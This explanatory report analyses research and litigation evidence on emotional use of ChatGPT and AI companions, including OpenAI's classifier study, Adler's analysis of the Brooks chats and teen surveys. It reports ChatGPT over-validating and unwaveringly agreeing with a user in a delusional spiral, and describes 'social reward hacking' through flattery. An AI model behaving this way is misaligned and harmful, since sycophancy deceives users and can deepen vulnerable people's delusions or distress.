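Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied how people use ChatGPT when nobody sets them a task, in the platform study reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time spoken conversation. They ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million conversations and compared heavy users with a random sample of other voice users. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day.

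Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never showed signs of emotional use in most categories. The top tenth of users in a given category showed signs regularly, and a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would largely hide this group, so a low average cannot rule out serious harm to a few people.

Phang and colleagues also collected 4,076 survey replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. In both groups, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend or found it more comfortable than talking face to face, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. The survey missed many voice mode users because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

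OpenAI followed the heavy users for up to three months. Most changed little, but some showed more emotional signs over time and others showed fewer. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the changes.

In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional conversation choose voice, so readers could wrongly infer from the conversation data alone that voice draws people into emotional use. The same kind of self-selection could explain much of the link between heavy use and loneliness.

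### How the classifiers work

The automated checks are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Each one is a question put to a language model, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the assistant has used a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. Five of the 25 classifiers in the first version check a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If a relevant theme appears, the software applies some of the other 20, which check for specific behavior by the user or the chatbot.

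Automated classifiers let OpenAI study private conversations without employees reading them, but also made errors hard to catch. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers mislabel some messages, and they checked them against only a small set of internal examples. Longer conversations also create more chances for false positives. When the researchers corrected for length in the trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained. In the smaller group of about 400 people with both survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, even if they are unreliable on any single message.

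### Adler's analysis of Brooks's chats

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained Brooks's transcripts and ran part of them through OpenAI's classifiers. In one conversation, the classifiers flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for "over-validation," 86% for "unwavering agreement" and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. Tech Justice Law Project reproduces his chart of the results in the Brooks complaint and attributes them to OpenAI's own safety tools.

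That attribution is probably right. According to Futurism, Adler used the classifiers that OpenAI released with its MIT research. His categories are not in the first version, which Phang and colleagues list in full. They most likely come from a second set of 53 classifiers, which OpenAI released at the same time but ran only on conversations from the trial. The classifiers behind the 83% figure therefore come from the same project as the study of 3 million conversations, but they are probably not the ones used in that study.

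The percentages describe one conversation, and Adler's own caption notes that the rate varied between conversations. They also lack a baseline. ChatGPT is generally agreeable, so nobody can tell how unusual 83% is without running the same classifiers on ordinary chats. The lawyers mostly omit this context. Researchers on a Stanford project that used language models to label the chats of 19 people recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions produced this way, along with manual checks. Readers can make some of those checks themselves because the complaint quotes many of ChatGPT's replies, which are plainly full of praise and agreement.

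Adler's work is more useful to the lawyers as evidence of what OpenAI could have done. They argue that a safer design was feasible, and he showed that a published tool could detect the pattern in Brooks's chats. That does not by itself show that OpenAI could have stopped the conversation, because Adler ran the software afterwards on chats he already knew had gone wrong. He did not test whether a live system could avoid interrupting large numbers of harmless conversations. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in practice, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

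The complaint's footnote dates Adler's post to October 2024, seven months before the conversations he analyzed. The year should evidently be 2025.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in an estimated 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. Brooks's lawyers quote a separate estimate, that 0.15% of weekly users have "conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

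The lawyers calculate the total correctly but misdescribe the smaller figure. They write that the 0.07% covers mania, psychosis "or acute suicidal ideation," but OpenAI's wording covers only psychosis and mania. The error conflates suicidal ideation with psychosis and mania, which matters because the claim in Brooks's case concerns delusions.

Neither percentage shows whether ChatGPT contributes to psychosis or suicidal thinking. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if ChatGPT did not exist, and some of those who use it would mention this in their chats. To find out whether the chatbot increases the number, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use it, or follow users from before they started. OpenAI could also compare the rates before and after the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A jump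 would not prove causation, but it would be much more informative than a single week's figures.

The estimates may be inaccurate. OpenAI did not explain its method in detail and warned that later figures might not be comparable, according to Georgetown Law (2025). Because these conditions are so rare, even small errors could distort the estimates. Wrongly flagging one healthy user in a thousand would alone produce a rate of 0.1%, higher than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI also had an interest in how the numbers looked, since it announced in the same post that it had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%.

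The figures are still relevant to the lawsuits because they show that OpenAI can look for signs of crisis across its whole user base, and that even a low rate of bad responses could affect many people. But like the sycophancy paper, they came out too late to show what the company knew during Brooks's crisis.

### What OpenAI knew by March 2025

The two March studies are better evidence on that point, because OpenAI's employees helped write them and they appeared before Brooks asked about pi in May. OpenAI had surveyed users in mid-November 2024 and built the first classifiers partly from earlier adversarial testing of GPT-4o. By March at the latest, the company knew that very heavy use was associated with emotional dependence and that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. Phang and colleagues also warned of "social reward hacking," in which a chatbot exploits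 social cues to win a user's approval, for example through flattery.

They also warned that harm from repeated use might not show up within a single conversation. In the Brooks complaint, the lawyers also cite a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 to argue that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts. If internal records confirm this, they could show that OpenAI kept relying on a kind of test its own researchers had described as inadequate for this risk.

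OpenAI can reasonably answer that the researchers reported small average differences, did not establish that long use caused them, and did not study delusions or suicide. Evidence that some heavy users feel dependent on a product does not show that it can make a healthy man psychotic. OpenAI could also point to the studies as a sign that it was taking the risk seriously. The March papers therefore support a duty to warn about dependence and prolonged use much better than a duty to warn about psychosis.

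According to Moore (2026), 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs." The letter came too late to help Brooks, but lawyers for someone injured after it was sent could cite it as evidence that developers had direct notice of the kind of harm he alleges.

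## Surveys of teenagers' use of AI companions

The OpenAI and MIT trial excluded minors, so the evidence on teenagers comes mainly from surveys. The best known is Common Sense Media's, the source of the claim that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. In later surveys that also cover mental health, young people who turn to chatbots for support report more loneliness and distress, but it is much harder to tell whether the chatbots cause any of it.

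### Common Sense Media's survey

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted it for Common Sense Media from April 30 to May 14, 2025. NORC drew 719 respondents from a panel of randomly selected households and 341 from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to take surveys. It weighted the answers to match the US teenage population. NORC gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, but acknowledges that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate one for volunteers.

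Some of the percentages describe all 1,060 teenagers, and others only the 758 who had used a companion.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had used an AI companion at least once | 72% | All teenagers |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% | All teenagers |
| Used one every day | 13% | All teenagers |
| Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% | All teenagers |
| Used one for emotional or mental health support | 12% | All teenagers |
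| Used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% | All teenagers |
| Had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | Users |
| Had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person | 33% | Users |
| Spent more time with friends than with companions | 80% | Users |
| Spent more time with companions than with friends | 6% | Users |

Common Sense Media's survey found that four in five teenage users of AI companions spent more time with friends than with companions. The most common reasons for using a companion were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), and Robb and Mann conclude in their report on the survey that most teenagers approach companions pragmatically. These findings do not support the claim by the organization's founder, James Steyer, in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) that this is "a generation that's replacing human connection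 with machines." The more worrying group is the 6% of users, about 4% of all teenagers, who spent more time with companions than with friends.

Robb and Mann report that 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, while 67% found them less satisfying. These percentages cover the whole sample, including the 28% who had never used a companion. Only 2% gave no answer, so many teenagers who had never used a companion must have answered anyway, which makes the figures weaker than they look.

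### Does ChatGPT count?

Respondents read that AI companions are like "digital friends or characters" they can chat with at any time. The definition distinguished companions from assistants that mainly answer questions or do tasks, and it excluded homework helpers. Its examples were Character.AI and Replika, but the term "could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions."

Including ChatGPT is reasonable because some people confide in it, but it makes the definition hard to apply. One of the listed uses was chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind," so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT about a hobby could truthfully answer yes. Robb and Mann warn that some respondents may also have counted homework help, which would inflate the total. They did not report which products the teenagers used, so readers cannot tell how much of the 72% reflects ChatGPT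 use.

A Pew Research Center survey suggests that the 72% figure for companion use is heavily inflated. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of them used AI chatbots of any kind. The question named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.AI as examples. Everyone who uses a companion uses a chatbot, so the share for companions should be the smaller of the two, but it is eight points larger, a gap too wide for sampling error alone to explain.

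Part of the gap could come from wording. Pew asked whether teenagers "ever use" a chatbot, and someone who had tried one only once might say no. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, instead asked whether they had ever used one. Among those aged 13 to 15, 71% had, as had 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The organization's 2025 figure for companions, 72%, is about the same as its figure for all chatbots a year later. Many teenagers in the earlier survey were probably describing ordinary use of ChatGPT. The 72% is better read as a rough estimate of how many had tried a chatbot, and is weak evidence of how many had an AI friend.

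### How many look for emotional support?

The surveys agree better on narrower questions. Pew asked teenagers who use chatbots whether they had ever used them for each of eight purposes. Of these users, 25% (16% of all teenagers) had used them for "casual conversation," and 18% (12% of all teenagers) had used them to "get emotional support or advice." Robb and Mann also found a 12% share for emotional or mental health support. This figure is much more trustworthy than the 72% because two research teams using different panels and definitions reached it within six months of each other.

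In Pew's survey, 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Pew's contractor reached teenagers through their parents, and 449 parents, about a fifth of those eligible, did not consent to having their child contacted. Weighting may not correct for the absence of these teenagers.

Other researchers have asked broader questions and found higher shares. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and found that more than one in eight had sought mental health advice from generative AI, according to Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*. In a University of Ottawa study of 39,761 students in four Ontario school boards, about 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for relationship advice, according to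 Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students*. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.

| Survey | Age or grade | Use of AI counted | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support from a companion | 12% |
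| Pew, fall 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND, early 2025 | 12–21 | Mental health advice | More than 1 in 8 |
| University of Ottawa, 2025–26 | Grades 4–12 | Help with feelings or advice about relationships | 21% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | About 32% |
| Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Middle and high school | Any use when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

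Some of the rise may be real, since the surveys with the highest figures are also among the most recent. But a student who is stressed about a chemistry test and asks ChatGPT to explain the material could be counted in the last row without seeking comfort. The Jed Foundation's figure for companionship itself was only a little more than one in ten.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found that 42% of high school students said they "or someone they know" had used AI for companionship, and nearly one in five said they or someone they know had had a romantic relationship with AI, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. This wording can raise the figures, because one student's relationship with an AI could lead many classmates to answer yes.

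### Distress among young people who use chatbots

The Jed Foundation surveyed students between October 2025 and April 2026 at 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programs. On average, students who used AI for companionship, emotional support or advice on problems, or when they were upset, had poorer mental health, were lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. The sample does not represent the country, because the participating schools may differ from others.

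A student with a history of suicidal thoughts may have had them years before first opening a chatbot, in which case the chatbot cannot have caused them. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data could not show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether distressed students are more likely to turn to AI.

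The University of Ottawa researchers found the same pattern in Ontario. Students who went to chatbots for emotional support or personal advice were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. The sample is very large, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same bias would affect 40,000 answers as much as 400, so the sample's size doesn't help show whether chatbot use leads to these problems or the problems lead students to chatbots.

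In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The difference in happiness was small, with daily users rating their lives 7.9 out of 10 on average and children who never used AI rating theirs 8.5. These comparisons are even weaker evidence about companions, because "AI" in this survey included homework tools and the summaries at the top of Google searches. Teenagers were also more likely than younger children to use AI daily. If they are lonelier too, age would explain part of the gap in loneliness.

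There is direct evidence that unhappy young people seek out chatbots. In the same survey, 5% of children said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot before a person. The share was 16% among the least happy children and 2% among the happiest. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 about using AI for mental health support. Those whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to have used AI this way, according to The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care*. As a reason for using it, 65% reported that they had no one they trusted to confide in.

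*AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* gives that survey's main figure, 12%, as the share of the young people surveyed who used AI for their mental health. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) gives it as the share among those who reported mental health struggles, which would make the share of all young people smaller.

### How a doubled rate can arise without any harm

A hypothetical example shows how large this kind of selection effect can be. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, of whom 200 are depressed, and AI companions have no effect on anyone. Half of the depressed students use companions, but only an eighth of the others do. Thirty percent of the depressed students and 5% of the rest report suicidal thoughts, whether or not they use a companion.

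| Group | Students | Reporting suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, use companions | 100 | 30 |
| Not depressed, use companions | 100 | 5 |
| **All who use companions** | **200** | **35 (17.5%)** |
| Depressed, do not use companions | 100 | 30 |
| Not depressed, do not use companions | 700 | 35 |
| **All who do not use companions** | **800** | **65 (about 8%)** |

A researcher who asked only about companion use and suicidal thoughts would find that users were more than twice as likely as non-users to report such thoughts. The whole difference arises because half of the users are depressed, compared with one in eight non-users.

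Now suppose that AI companions do harm depressed students, raising their rate of suicidal thoughts from 30% to 40%. The rate among all users becomes 22.5%. A researcher who saw only that number could not tell how much of the gap between users and non-users came from harm. Comparing depressed users with depressed non-users would show the harm, because their rates would be 40% and 30% instead of equal.

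Comparing companion users with non-users among depressed students could overstate the harm from companions, because the most severely depressed students may be the most likely to use them. It could also understate the harm if companions make some students depressed in the first place, since the comparison wouldn't count that depression as harm.

Researchers can reduce both problems by measuring students' mental health before they start using companions and surveying them again over months or years. None of the surveys described here did this. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its 2026 survey, but with new groups of children each time, so it will show population trends but not how individual children change.

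Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, which created another opportunity to study the app's effects. Those teenagers lost access because of the company's decision, not because their mood or friendships had changed. Researchers who had questioned them beforehand could compare their later mental health with that of similar teenagers who had never used the app. The comparison would be imperfect, because some users probably moved to other chatbots or gave a false age, and losing a companion might itself be upsetting for a while.

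Cause could also run in both directions, with young people who have worse mental health seeking out AI, which may then make their problems worse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who worked on neither the Jed Foundation's survey nor Common Sense Media's, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest this.

### Signs of benefit

The surveys contain some evidence that chatbots help, but it is no stronger than the evidence of harm. Robb and Mann report that 39% of companion users had applied in real life social skills they practiced with a companion. Another 60% said they did not use companions for practice. That leaves almost nobody who practiced a skill without using it, but the published answers include no option for that outcome. The 39% figure therefore mostly measures how many users practice and gives very little evidence about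 whether practice works.

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to get mental health support. Among those who were often or sometimes lonely, the share was 48%. The survey did not establish how many children followed up on these referrals.

### Reasons for caution

Selection is a good objection to the claim that surveys prove harm, but it is also a reason for companies to be careful. In the invented school, companions hurt nobody, but half of their users are depressed. A company with users like these should expect many of its chatbot's conversations to be with young people in trouble. If the chatbot handles a crisis badly, as companion chatbots often did when pediatricians rated their replies, the mistake will reach the people most likely to be hurt by it.

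Adults may not find out about problems in time to help. Among children who had used chatbots in the 2026 survey, 17% had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Pew found that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did.

Surveys of this size would also miss rare but severe harm. If companions contributed to one suicide attempt for every 10,000 users, a sample with 758 users would most likely contain no case.

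The surveys came too late to serve as a warning in the earliest cases. RAND's researchers began questioning young people in February 2025, a year after Sewell Setzer died. If an injury happened after the surveys appeared, lawyers could cite them to argue that the company should have expected lonely and depressed teenagers among its users. This argument does not require proof that the chatbot made them lonely or depressed.
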